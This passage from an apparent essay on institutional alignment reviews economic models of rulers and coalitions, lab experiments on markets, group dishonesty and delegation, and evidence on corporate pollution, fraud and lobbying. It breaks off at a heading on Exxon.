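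Nobody in this model has to care about anyone else. But efficiency is a weak form of alignment, because a market weights what people want by what they can pay. If a rich cat owner offers 200 pounds for a dose of a scarce drug and a poor patient can offer only 50, the cat gets it. This is efficient because giving the dose to the patient would make the cat's owner worse off. Suppose each doubling of a person's spending adds the same amount to their satisfaction. A competitive market then gives the same result as a planner who weights each person's satisfaction in proportion to their spending.

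Critics of the theorem point out that no real market meets its conditions. Upjohn's customers did not know how dangerous Panalba was, and polluting firms harm their neighbours. Defenders can reply that the theorem is useful for working out where to look for failures, and that many ordinary markets, such as the one for coffee, come close enough to its conditions to work well.

The conditions also help to separate gains in capability that serve people better from those that don't. A company that learns to make its product more cheaply violates none of the conditions, and competition passes much of the saving on to customers. Learning to buy up rivals, hide defects or move costs onto outsiders also makes a company more capable, but it violates the conditions.

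### The stationary bandit

Rulers face less competition than companies do and can take what they want by force, so it is less obvious why they would serve anyone. Olson found an answer in 1920s China, where warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his subjects heavily but also suppressed bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. Unlike a roving bandit, who takes everything and moves on, a *stationary bandit* like Feng will tax the same people again next year, so he wants them to have a reason to plant crops. Olson calls such a stake in the prosperity of the whole society an *encompassing interest*.

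In a simplified version, people produce 1 − t when the tax rate is t, so they work less as the tax rises and stop at 100%. Revenue is t(1 − t), which is highest at t = 1/2. A ruler who cares only about revenue therefore takes half of what people produce and leaves them the other half, even without kindness or pressure from voters.

Now suppose the ruler is a group whose members also earn a share F of the income left after tax. The group's total income is t(1 − t) + F(1 − t)², and the tax rate that maximises it is

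t = (1 − 2F) / (2(1 − F))

for F up to one half. Beyond that point, the group does best not to tax at all.

| Share of after-tax income, F | Tax rate | Output | Ruling group's total | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A group that earns half of the private income loses more from the damage its taxes do than it gains from the revenue. *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* (McGuire 2015) restates the fuller model that McGuire and Olson published in 1996, which includes spending on public goods. In that model too, the share of the private economy that the rulers own matters most. If they own enough of it, they tax only to pay for public goods.

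Olson derives a similar rule for any group that can redistribute income to itself. The group gains by taking more until the next dollar it takes costs the country one dollar divided by the group's share of national income. An autocrat who receives a third of national income stops when the next dollar would cost the country three. A lobby whose members earn 1% of national income has no reason to stop until the next dollar would cost the country a hundred. Olson concedes that a democracy run by narrow lobbies can therefore waste more than a dictatorship.

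All of this restraint exists because output falls as taxes rise. If output stays at 1 whatever the ruler takes, as it might with an oil field run by foreign contractors, revenue is simply t and the ruler takes everything. So does a ruling group that earns half of the private income, because its taxes no longer reduce output. For cases in between, let output be 1 − et, where e is the fraction that would disappear under a 100% tax. The revenue-maximising rate is 1/(2e), which rises from a half when e = 1 to two-thirds when e = 0.75 and reaches 100% when e = 0.5. In this model, the ruler takes everything once at least half of the output would continue without people's cooperation, even if the rest still depends on them.

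Olson regards the model's assumption of a patient ruler as its main weakness. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 5 a year in taxes. A king who expects to reign for fifty years gains more by taxing it, but one who expects to fall within ten gains more by seizing it. An autocrat also can't make a binding promise not to seize property, because no court can enforce it. Olson thinks this gave subjects good reason to wish their king a long life, and explains why fast growth under a dictator seldom outlasts one or two rulers.

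In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen raises a different objection, that rulers such as Stalin and Mao may have been maximising personal power instead of revenue. Such a ruler might oppose reform because a richer and freer society could overthrow him. Olson's account partly covers this, since he expects autocrats to spend their revenue on armies, prestige and conquest, and they need a productive country to pay for them. But this doesn't resolve Cowen's point about reform, because even a patient ruler may prefer a poorer country if prosperity threatens his survival.

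A government that invests heavily does not necessarily care about its people's interests. McGuire shows that an autocrat may provide more public capital than a benevolent government would. High taxes can shrink the economy so much that the autocrat invests more to make up for the lost revenue.

### How many supporters a leader needs

Even an autocrat depends on some people to stay in office. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out selectorate theory, which describes any political system by two numbers. S is the size of the *selectorate*, everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. W is the size of the *winning coalition*, the smallest number of them whose support the leader needs. In a democracy the selectorate is the electorate, while in a dictatorship it may be party members or army officers.

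Suppose a leader has $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to each resident of the country. A leader who needs 10 supporters can instead give them $100 each, which they will prefer. With 100 supporters, the money comes to $10 each, so they will prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to them. If the country has 10,000 residents, the leader with 10 supporters gives up public benefits worth $200,000 to hand out $1,000.

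A larger selectorate makes a leader's supporters more loyal. If a challenger takes over, a supporter of the old leader has only a W/S chance of a lasting place in the new coalition. When a leader needs 10 people out of a selectorate of 1,000, this chance is 1%. Supporters will then accept fairly small rewards, and the leader can keep more of the money. Leaders therefore do best with a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate, as in a one-party state with rigged elections.

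Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, add the threat of revolution and so take up the danger that Cowen describes. In their model, the government's revenue is

R + N × r × f(g)

where R is revenue that needs little work from citizens, such as oil income or foreign aid. N is the number of taxpayers, r is the tax rate, and f(g) is how much each of them produces when the government provides an amount g of public goods. Some public goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, make people more productive but also make it easier for them to organise a revolt. A threatened leader who lives on taxes can't suppress these freedoms without losing revenue and may do better to grant more of them. A leader with a large R can afford to suppress them.

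The statistical support for selectorate theory is weaker than it first appeared. The original analysis reported that coalition size predicted good government even after controlling for democracy, which is highly correlated with it. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that the method attributed everything the two had in common to coalition size. When they controlled for democracy properly, 33 of 70 results either lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction. The original analysis had linked the largest coalitions to almost 13.5 more years of life expectancy than the smallest, a figure Clarke and Stone consider more than four times too high.

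The researchers who proposed the theory accepted the criticism of their method but maintained that coalition size predicts how many public goods a government provides. Smith's *Replication Data for: A New Indicator of Coalition Size* describes a newer measure for testing this against standard indicators of regime type. Clarke and Stone's criticism doesn't affect the logic of the $1,000 example, but it raises doubt about whether real democracies provide more public goods because their leaders need more supporters or because of something else about them, such as independent courts.

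### Dependence, breadth and rivalry

Capability on its own changes little in these models. If better technology makes the stationary bandit's country ten times as productive, the best tax rate is still one half. The people are ten times richer, and their ruler serves them no more or less faithfully than before. But if the technology also lets half of the output continue without the people's cooperation, the ruler takes everything and the people end up with nothing, even though the country could be ten times as rich.

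Together the models predict that alignment depends on whether an institution needs people's willing cooperation, how broad a group holds power over it, and what its rivals compete for. Rivalry can help or harm people. Two drug companies that compete on price serve their customers, who can see the price and go elsewhere, but if the companies compete on speed by skipping a year of tests, customers can't see the omission and are worse off. An even balance of strength among would-be rulers can lead them to share power. Olson traces English democracy to the settlement of 1689, when no faction was strong enough to rule alone and each preferred sharing power in Parliament to living under another's autocracy.

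Extra capability can push these factors in either direction. A state that grows stronger by employing engineers and teachers depends more on its people, while one that grows stronger through oil, or through machines that replace workers, depends on them less. Goodhart's law applies here too, because tax revenue is a decent proxy for prosperity only while it comes from people who work less when treated badly.

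However, rulers who need people's labour may still mistreat them, as slaveholders do to slaves they depend on completely. People can restrain a stationary bandit by producing less when he treats them badly, but he can use force to take that option away. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive produced too little beyond their own food to justify guarding them. Farming increased what a captive could produce, which made people more valuable to rulers but also increased the incentive to enslave them.

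## Laboratory experiments: do people behave worse in groups and markets?

The rulers and companies in formal models care only about their own gain, but real people usually have some conscience. To test whether people still act on it inside an institution, researchers can randomly assign them to decide alone or with others and compare their choices. Armstrong's boards and questionnaire respondents faced different tasks, but later experiments give everyone nearly the same choice, usually between taking a small sum of money and preventing harm to somebody outside the room.

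### The price of a mouse

In 2012 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn money to let a laboratory mouse die. The mice were left over from animal research, and laboratories would have killed them without the experiment. The experimenters bought and cared for every mouse a participant saved. Participants watched a video of mice dying in gas. Of the people who made the choice alone, 45.9% took 10 euros and let the mouse die.

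Other participants traded in pairs. A "seller" and a "buyer" bargained over how to divide 20 euros, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. Over ten rounds, 72.2% of sellers were willing to accept 10 euros or less at least once. The figure was 75.9% in a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers, which Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm* describes. Falk and Szech concluded in *Morals and Markets* (2013) that markets erode moral values. In *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), the University of Bonn's announcement of the results, Falk points to the excuses markets offer traders, such as the thought that someone else will trade if they don't. Szech adds that people trading morally neutral goods behave much as they do alone, because they don't need an excuse.

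The economists Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, reply that the result should be judged by how many mice died. The share barely differed, at 45.9% when people decided alone and 47.7% in the two-person market. Falk and Szech argue that the market figure should have been much lower, because if people had kept their private standards, both traders would have been willing to accept 10 euros in only 21.1% of pairs (45.9% × 45.9%). But a buyer willing to accept 5 euros can offer a reluctant seller 15, so more than 21.1% of pairs could have made a deal without anyone lowering their standards. Alignment concerns results, and by that test the two-person market did about as badly as people deciding alone.

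Breyer and Weimann also think Falk and Szech called the wrong group a "market". Someone choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate faces a fixed price and decides alone, like the people in the experiment who chose between 10 euros and saving the mouse. That is a good reason not to blame markets in general, but it doesn't settle whether joint decisions are worse than individual ones.

A more serious problem is that the people who decided alone chose once, while the traders had ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of trading from the effect of repetition in an experiment with 666 students in Zurich. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters did not make a 60-franc donation that would have paid for a leprosy patient's operation in India. The table shows how many participants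 were willing to accept 10 francs or less.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two-person market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing people who decided alone for one round with people who took part in a market for ten rounds closely reproduced Falk and Szech's result. But when both groups had the same number of rounds, the market made no significant difference.

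Part of the effect of repetition comes from counting a participant who refuses nine times and accepts once as accepting. If each person's median choice is counted instead, the ten-round figures fall to about 57% in both settings, still well above 41%. The average choice did not get worse from round to round. About 60% of the people who decided alone ten times varied their choices, and their most generous choices looked just like the choices of people who had only one round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that a generous choice in one round may have made people feel entitled to a selfish one in another, which psychologists call moral licensing. This matters for institutions because a loan officer or a drug inspector makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, and a single lapse can cause harm.

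### If I don't, someone else will

In both of these two-person markets, a trader could save the mouse or pay for the operation by refusing to deal. In many real markets, refusing may not help. If a passenger gives up a flight for the sake of the climate, somebody else may just take the cheap seat. People who use the *replacement argument* reason that their refusal would change nothing, because another person would take their place, so they may as well take the money.

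Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, varied how true this argument was. Groups of five buyers and five sellers traded, and every trade cancelled a 1.50-euro donation to UNICEF, enough to vaccinate two people against measles. The first trades gave the buyer and seller 3.80 euros to share, but the last gave them only 20 cents. After the first two-fifths of the possible trades, each trade cost UNICEF more than it earned the traders.

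One kind of market limited each person to one trade and another limited each person to three, so anyone who abstained reduced the number of trades the group could make. In the unrestricted market, any buyer or seller could make all fifteen trades, so one person's abstention might not save any donations. Each kind of market had 100 participants.

| Limit per person | Trades made, as a share of those possible | People who tried to trade when only 20 cents was left to share |
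|---|---|---|
| One trade | 75.5% | 16% |
| Three trades | 78.3% | 32% |
| No limit | 99% | 83% |

When the people from the unrestricted market decided alone, only 9% of them would cancel a donation for 20 cents.

Ziegler and colleagues tested whether a few ruthless traders had produced this result by making most of the trades. They formed groups entirely of people with middling concern for the donations, and these groups still made 99.8% of the possible trades. In another test, they told participants how many people had tried to trade at the same point in an earlier session. Among those who moved first, 70% tried to trade after hearing that many others had, compared with 44% after hearing that nobody had. People seem to have traded because they expected others to, and this made the expectation true.

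On average, the traders themselves rated such trades as at best "somewhat socially inappropriate", and ratings in the unrestricted market were no more lenient than in the other two. One participant wrote afterwards that the selfishness had almost made them cry. The experiment is perhaps the clearest laboratory example of a collective producing results that its own members reject. Traders also left the market underestimating how much other people cared about the donations.

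Ziegler and colleagues disagree with Bartling and colleagues about simpler markets. They had people who decided alone repeat their choice as often as the traders traded. Over four rounds, 59% of people who decided alone cancelled a donation at least once for 1.50 euros or less, compared with 89% in the one-trade market. But they had not planned this comparison, and in the first round the gap was only 13 percentage points, which is weak evidence of a difference. It is still unsettled whether people behave worse in a market where everyone's refusal counts.

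Findings also conflict on when people use the replacement argument. Ziegler and colleagues cite an experiment by Bartling and Özdemir in which participants did not use it if a social norm clearly condemned the selfish act. But the UNICEF traders recognised such a norm and broke it anyway. A norm may need to be stronger than "somewhat inappropriate" to hold, or it may be easier to ignore during fast trading.

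If people behave badly because of the replacement argument, removing the worst of them will do little to reduce bad behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues doubt that dissolving Purdue Pharma will solve the opioid crisis as long as other firms can take over its sales. They suggest limiting how much each trader can sell, so that an individual's refusal makes a difference again, or taxing the harmful trade.

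The same reasoning applies inside organisations, which, as Runciman points out, function regardless of who staffs them. The only clerk in a village might be able to stop an unjust order by refusing to process it, but a clerk in a large agency can expect a colleague to process it instead. Having replaceable staff makes a large institution reliable, but it may also make its members' consciences a weaker check on what it does. No experiment has shown this happening as an organisation grows, but it is a plausible way for greater capability to reduce alignment.

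### Forty-five ways to ask the same question

Each of these experiments tests a broad question with one particular game, and a different game might give a different answer. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, measured how much the choice of design matters. They asked research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, chose 50 of the 95 designs at random, and ran the 45 whose teams delivered working software. They randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the designs, about 400 to each.

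The teams designed very different experiments. In one, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and could lie about it. Those in the competitive version earned a bonus if they reported more than a rival. In another, people competed for a £10 prize by positioning sliders on a screen, and then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity. A third awarded symbolic medals for a coding task and then let people raise or lower one another's earnings.

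Across all 45 designs, competition made behaviour slightly worse, with an average effect (Cohen's d) of −0.085 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.147 to −0.022. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group differ. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. An ordinary experiment would need roughly 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small.

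The differences between designs were bigger than the average effect. Only five of the 45 designs produced a result that met the project's strict significance standard, and one of those found that competition improved behaviour. Chance differences in who took part explain some of the variation, but Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect also varies between designs, with a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten.

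Even the small average may overstate the effect. The half of the designs that other teams rated better showed no clear effect. In four designs, competitors and non-competitors dropped out at noticeably different rates, and adjusting for this shrinks the average to about −0.065. But participants competed online with strangers for small sums, and effects might be larger in a laboratory or a workplace.

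The project is the best evidence on competition in general. Huber and colleagues fixed their main analysis in advance and reported every design, so they could not pick out the striking results. Quoting the rise from 45.9% to 75.9% among the mouse traders as the effect of markets on morals means relying on a single design. But the average effect can be small even if the effect is large in particular settings. In the three designs described above, each person's own choice determined how much they lied, gave or took away, so nobody could say that someone else would have done it anyway. People in the unrestricted UNICEF market did not have that individual control, and nearly every possible trade took place.

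### Lying together

Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi introduced a test of dishonesty in pairs in 2015. Two people in separate cubicles each roll a die in private. The first player reports a number, and the second sees it before rolling and reporting their own. If the numbers match, each player earns that many euros. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time, but the pairs claimed to match 82% of the time, according to *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* (Gross and De Dreu, 2020). People who played both roles alone for the same rewards claimed fewer matches.

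A later replication found the same pattern but a smaller effect. Du, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty*, sat 30 pairs of students face to face and hid a camera in each dice box, so they could count lies directly. Pairs lied to produce a match in 31.6% of rounds, compared with 15.3% for 27 people who played alone. The difference came mostly from the second player, whose report decided whether both got paid. Pairs lied more as the game went on, but people playing alone did not.

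*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people in 21 tasks of this kind. Groups lied more when the rewards were higher and when their lies harmed no third party. They also lied more in laboratories than in field studies, so figures such as 82% probably exaggerate dishonesty elsewhere. Research on dishonesty also has a credibility problem because journals have retracted some papers amid allegations of data fraud.

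*Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports seven preregistered studies that found no credible evidence that people lie more in company because they feel bound to their partner. Mokos, Fedor and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, tested another possible reason, that people follow a partner's bad example. They told participants that they were playing with someone at another university, but the partner was really a computer. Participants did not cheat significantly more in games where the computer reported suspiciously high numbers.

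Mokos and colleagues did find more cheating when a win also sent a small donation to charity, perhaps because people find it easier to justify a lie that helps someone else. Honest players would average about 3.3 matches in 20 rounds. In the ordinary game, the median was 3 with either an honest or a dishonest partner. With the donation, it rose to 4 with an honest partner and 5 with a dishonest one, but only the increase with a dishonest partner was clear in a direct comparison with the ordinary game.

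Children behave similarly. In another paper called *Collaborative Dishonesty*, Abuova, Tietz and Grueneisen (2025) had 192 children aged six to eight in Kazakhstan roll dice behind a screen and report how many stars came up. Each reported star earned the child two stickers in one version, while in the other the child and a partner got one sticker each. The children exaggerated in both versions, but more when the partner benefited too, even though each lie then earned them only half as many stickers.

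People in institutions often have this excuse. An employee who hides a defect protects colleagues' jobs as well as their own, and can think of it as loyalty. Experiments find that groups are more honest when their lies harm others. Making the harm more prominent might therefore partly help, as Leib recommends in *Scientific American*. That is harder in a large organisation, where the person who edits a safety report may never meet a patient.

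Groups can also spread honesty. Gross and De Dreu first measured how willing people were to obey a pointless rule. Participants placed 30 balls in either of two buckets and were told to use the one that paid half as much. About two weeks later, they played the dice game in groups of four, changing partners each round. Groups made up entirely of people who had tended to break the rule claimed matches in 64% of rounds. With one rule-follower in the group, the figure fell to 50%, and even pairs of rule-breakers cheated less. Adding one rule-breaker to a group of rule-followers made almost no difference. Groups of only rule-followers claimed matches in 37% of rounds, compared with 38% for groups with one rule-breaker.

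Even the groups of rule-followers claimed more than twice as many matches as honest reporting would produce. Still, the mix of people mattered, which looks like the opposite of the result in the UNICEF market, where changing the mix made no difference. This may be because nobody can replace the second player in a round of the dice game, so if that player reports honestly, the pair can match only by luck. In the unrestricted market, someone else could always make the trade. Similarly, an honest official can block a payment if two officials must sign it, but is as easy to replace as a trader if any official may sign.

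### Rival groups and hired hands

Groups also tend to treat one another worse than individuals do. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut and colleagues, 2003) reviews 130 comparisons of groups and individuals in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Groups were generally more competitive, especially when the conflict of interest was severe and when members had to reach a joint decision. The paper attributes this to greater greed and greater fear of being exploited.

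However, groups can become more cooperative than individuals as they gain experience. In *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games* (2016), John Kagel and Peter McGee had two-person teams and individuals play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The teams cooperated less than the individuals at first but soon cooperated more. If teams are better at working out when cooperation benefits them, greater capability could make them better partners in repeated dealings, but it would not help outsiders who have nothing to offer in return.

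People can also behave badly by having somebody else act for them. When others share in a decision, people feel less responsible for it, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. In another study by Falk and Szech that Ziegler and colleagues describe, almost a third of participants gave up money to make it less clear that a morally questionable outcome depended on them.

Hiring an agent has a similar effect. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber had some people divide money between themselves and a stranger, while others hired an agent to divide it. Strangers received much less when an agent decided, often almost nothing. People could choose agents who shared less, and agents wanted to be chosen, so agents shared little without anyone having to tell them to. A company's owners can get the same result by rewarding managers for profit without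 asking how they make it.

The agent can also be a machine. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues paid people according to reported die rolls. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they instead set a goal for a machine on a scale between accuracy and profit. How vague the instructions are seems to matter, because people who had to give the machine explicit rules cheated less. Researchers have started to look for similar patterns among AI agents that work in teams, but in this experiment the dishonesty began with the people giving the instructions.

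### What students with twenty euros cannot do

Random assignment lets these experiments show that a setting changes how people behave, which the history of companies and governments can rarely do. The UNICEF traders did not differ in character between markets, so the rules must explain why they traded so much more in one of them. By contrast, an observer of the real opioid trade could never be sure whether it corrupted people or attracted already corrupt people.

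But none of the experiments made a group more capable and then measured whether its results got better or worse for the people affected. Adding members, rounds or rivals changes the setting without necessarily giving the group more power over outcomes. Researchers could come closer by giving the same group more money, better information or a wider choice of actions, and measuring how much harm it did relative to the benefit it gained. Even then, they would decide in advance what the group could do, whereas a growing company can find options nobody planned for.

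Laboratory groups also lack most of what restrains real institutions, such as courts, journalists and concern for their reputation. They lack most of what makes real institutions dangerous, too. Upjohn, for example, could fight its regulator, while the traders in Falk and Szech's experiment could only choose between taking money and saving a mouse.

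## The record of companies and markets

The record of real companies is harder to interpret than an experiment, because nobody randomly assigns companies to be large or small. Most of the evidence comes from economists who estimate benefits and harms that don't appear in company accounts.

### Who gets the benefit of new technology

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that firms keep about 2.2% of the total gains from the new technology they introduce, and the rest goes to other people. He used figures for American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, reasoning that profits would rise along with productivity if innovators kept the gains, but prices would fall if rivals quickly copied them. He estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the gains at first and that this share shrinks by about a fifth each year.

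Some of that productivity growth came from public research and better schooling, which earn no company a profit, so the figure probably understates the share of the gains that firms keep from their own ideas. It also leaves out harm to third parties, such as the harm from leaded petrol. But even if the true share were ten times as high, most of the benefit would still go to people outside the innovating firm, which is roughly what the first welfare theorem predicts where competition works.

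Competition may have weakened since. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power*, estimate that the average American firm charged 21% more than its marginal cost in 1980 and 61% more in 2016. Critics reply that much of the increase disappears if costs include overheads such as marketing and management, which have grown.

The fall in extreme poverty is a much bigger benefit, but it is harder to credit to companies. By the World Bank's measure, the share of the world's population living on less than $2.15 a day fell from about 38% in 1990 to about 9% in 2019. A large part of this fall was in China, where poverty dropped steeply after the government let farmers sell crops for their own profit and opened the country to private and foreign firms.

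In *Capitalism and Extreme Poverty* (2023), Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel dispute the usual view that capitalism reduced poverty. They argue from wages, heights and death rates that its spread from the sixteenth century onwards often made people poorer, and that lasting improvement came mostly in the twentieth century, with anti-colonial and socialist movements. With Michail Moatsos, they also recalculated Chinese poverty using the local cost of basic needs. On that measure, the poverty rate averaged 5.6% in the 1980s, when the state still supplied cheap food and housing, and peaked at 68% during the market reforms of the 1990s.

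The two measures differ so much because a low income buys more food when the state keeps food prices low. But the state's supply of cheap food was not reliable, since tens of millions of people had starved under central planning around 1960. Markets clearly helped to raise incomes in China, but a powerful state was also building roads and schools, and the poverty figures don't show how much each contributed.

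### Damage that no company pays for

*Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy* (Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus, 2011) estimates, in dollars, the harm each American industry's air pollution did to other people in 2002. It uses a computer model to add one extra ton of a pollutant at a single source and calculate where the wind would carry it, how many people would breathe it, and what the resulting deaths, illness and crop losses were worth. Repeating this for six pollutants at each of 10,000 sources produced 60,000 dollar values per ton, which the paper multiplies by actual emissions.

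The total came to 184 billion dollars a year. They compared each industry's damage with its value added, which is what it sells minus what it buys from other firms.

| Industry | Damage (billion dollars a year) | Damage as a multiple of value added |
|---|---|---|
| Solid waste incineration | 4.9 | 6.72 |
| Sewage treatment | 2.1 | 4.69 |
| Coal-fired power | 53.4 | 2.20 |
| Livestock | 14.8 | 0.56 |
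| Crops | 15.3 | 0.34 |
| Road haulage | 9.2 | 0.10 |

In seven industries, the damage exceeded the value added. The country may still have been better off with them. Sewage works, for example, prevent disease, and their fees don't reflect all of that benefit. If coal plants had to pay for their pollution, they would emit less and charge more for electricity. Muller and colleagues conclude that regulators had set the limit on sulphur dioxide far too high, and that the right limit would have reduced the damage by about 30 billion dollars a year.

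Most of the economy looks much better, with damage at about 1% of value added in manufacturing as a whole and close to zero in finance, retail and health care. Climate damage is also concentrated in a few industries. Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer multiplied the direct greenhouse gas emissions of about 15,000 public companies by an estimate of the harm each ton does. The damage averaged 44% of operating profits, according to the University of Mannheim (2023), but the median was 3.6%. Utilities, materials, energy and transport caused 89% of the total damage.

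Greenstone and colleagues say their data cannot divide responsibility between a firm and its customers. The economist Paul Romer, discussing the study with the Associated Press (2023), gave the example of moving house from New York to Boston. The emissions count against the removal company, but if the figures put it out of business, Romer would drive the furniture himself and emit just as much.

### Companies that deceive their owners

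Companies harm their own investors as well as outsiders. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how often large American companies mislead their investors. Nobody can count undetected frauds, so they studied the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron and about a fifth of other large public companies. After Enron's fraud came to light in late 2001, Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and short-sellers searched them for further scandals.

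This scrutiny exposed old frauds at about three times the rate found in other companies. If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than the rest, ordinary scrutiny catches at most about 33% of frauds, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. Dividing the rate of detected fraud by 33% suggests that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. A looser measure, which counts any misstatement of accounts beyond clerical errors, gives 41%.

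Dyck and colleagues call the 10% a lower bound, because even the extra scrutiny must have missed some frauds. The bound holds only if Andersen's clients were typical, and earlier studies comparing them with other auditors' clients support this. But the data centre on the years around 2000, when detected fraud was unusually common. The word "fraud" is also a little strong, since the companies settled these cases out of court and no judge ruled on intent.

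Combining that rate with estimates of how much value fraud destroys gives a yearly cost of 1.6% of the value of public companies, or 830 billion dollars in 2021. Managers are supposed to put shareholders' interests first, and the pretend Upjohn boards did serve their shareholders, but much of the loss from fraud falls on shareholders.

### Do larger firms behave worse?

None of these figures shows whether firms get worse as they become more capable. Most researchers have measured size, which is only a rough stand-in for capability.

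The evidence on harm per unit of output conflicts. *Organizational Size and Pollution* (Grant, Jones and Bergesen, 2002) found that large American chemical plants released toxic substances at a higher rate than small ones. *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?* (Shapiro and Walker, 2018) found that more productive plants tend to emit less per unit of output, presumably because they waste less. The second finding is mildly encouraging, since productivity is arguably a better measure of capability than size. Firms that do the same work also differ a lot. Among diesel railways, Greenstone and colleagues found carbon damage ranging from 14.7% to 31% of profits.

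Larger firms break more rules. Baucus and Near (1991), in *Can Illegal Corporate Behavior Be Predicted?*, studied Fortune 500 companies and found that the larger ones were more likely to behave illegally, especially in fast-changing and prosperous industries. Some of this is because larger firms have more chances to break a rule. If every factory has a 2% chance of a violation each year, a firm with a hundred factories has an 87% chance of at least one, even though its factories are no worse than a smaller firm's. Regulators may also inspect large firms more often, which would overstate the effect of size, or large firms may hide violations better, which would understate it. Dyck and colleagues' detection method could help correct for these biases, but their main sample includes only firms with more than 750 million dollars in assets.

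The link with size is clearest in politics. *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2014) found that only about 10% of American public companies lobby the federal government in a given year. These are mostly the larger companies, and nearly all lobby again the next year. Lobbying also appears to save companies money. *Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) found that firms that spent more on lobbying tended to pay lower tax rates the following year.

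Money doesn't reliably buy new laws, however. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the richer side won only slightly more often than the poorer side, and that policy usually stayed the same. But a company that profits from a harm only needs policy to stay the same. Its capability may therefore matter most for how long it can delay a correction. Averages across hundreds of firms tend to hide this effect.

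### Cleaner air, after twenty-two years

In October 1948, still weather trapped smoke from U.S. Steel's works over the town of Donora, Pennsylvania, and the smoke killed 20 people within days. Congress passed its first air pollution law in 1955, but that law only paid for research. The Clean Air Act set strong national limits in 1970, 22 years after Donora.

Muller (2019), in *Long-Run Environmental Accounting in the U.S. Economy*, estimates that air pollution did damage worth roughly 30% of output in the years after the Second World War and less than 10% in 2016. American industry became more capable throughout this period, but the harm its pollution did to outsiders grew relative to output before 1970 and shrank after the Clean Air Act passed that year.

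The timing alone doesn't prove that the law was responsible, since factories might have become cleaner anyway or moved abroad. Shapiro and Walker tested these explanations for 1990 to 2008, when manufacturers' emissions of air pollutants fell by 60% even though their output rose. They attribute most of the fall to stricter regulation, and little of it to a shift towards cleaner products or to better productivity.

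The benefits of the Clean Air Act appear to have far exceeded its costs. In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the Act had cost about half a trillion dollars between 1970 and 1990 and brought benefits of about 22 trillion. The agency was assessing its own work, and its estimate depends heavily on how many deaths it thinks cleaner air prevented. *Rethinking Air Quality Regulation*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank sceptical of regulation, makes a similar point about 2006 to 2016. In those years EPA rules accounted for at least 71% of the measured benefits of all major federal regulations and 55% of the costs, and most of the benefits came from estimates of deaths avoided by reducing fine particles. But even the EPA's low estimate of the benefits from 1970 to 1990, 5.6 trillion dollars, is more than ten times the cost.

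Estimates of the remaining damage also vary with the value placed on a life. Stanford University reports research that put the damage at 790 billion dollars in 2014, or about 5% of GDP. Muller and colleagues found only 184 billion for 2002, when the air was dirtier. Their own checks showed that their total changes a lot with assumptions about the value of a life, the victims' ages and how deadly particles are. Trends within a single study are more reliable, and in the research Stanford reports, damage fell by 20% between 2008 and 2014.

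Clay and Muller (2019), in *Recent Increases in Air Pollution*, found that fine-particle pollution in the United States fell by 24.2% from 2009 to 2016, then rose by 5.5% over the next two years. They linked the rise to 9,700 extra deaths in 2018 and examined economic activity, wildfires and enforcement of the Clean Air Act as possible causes (Wiker, 2019, *Harder To Breathe*). If weaker enforcement contributed, companies had not come to want clean air for its own sake and still needed regulators to make them limit pollution.

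### Accurate forecasts at Exxon

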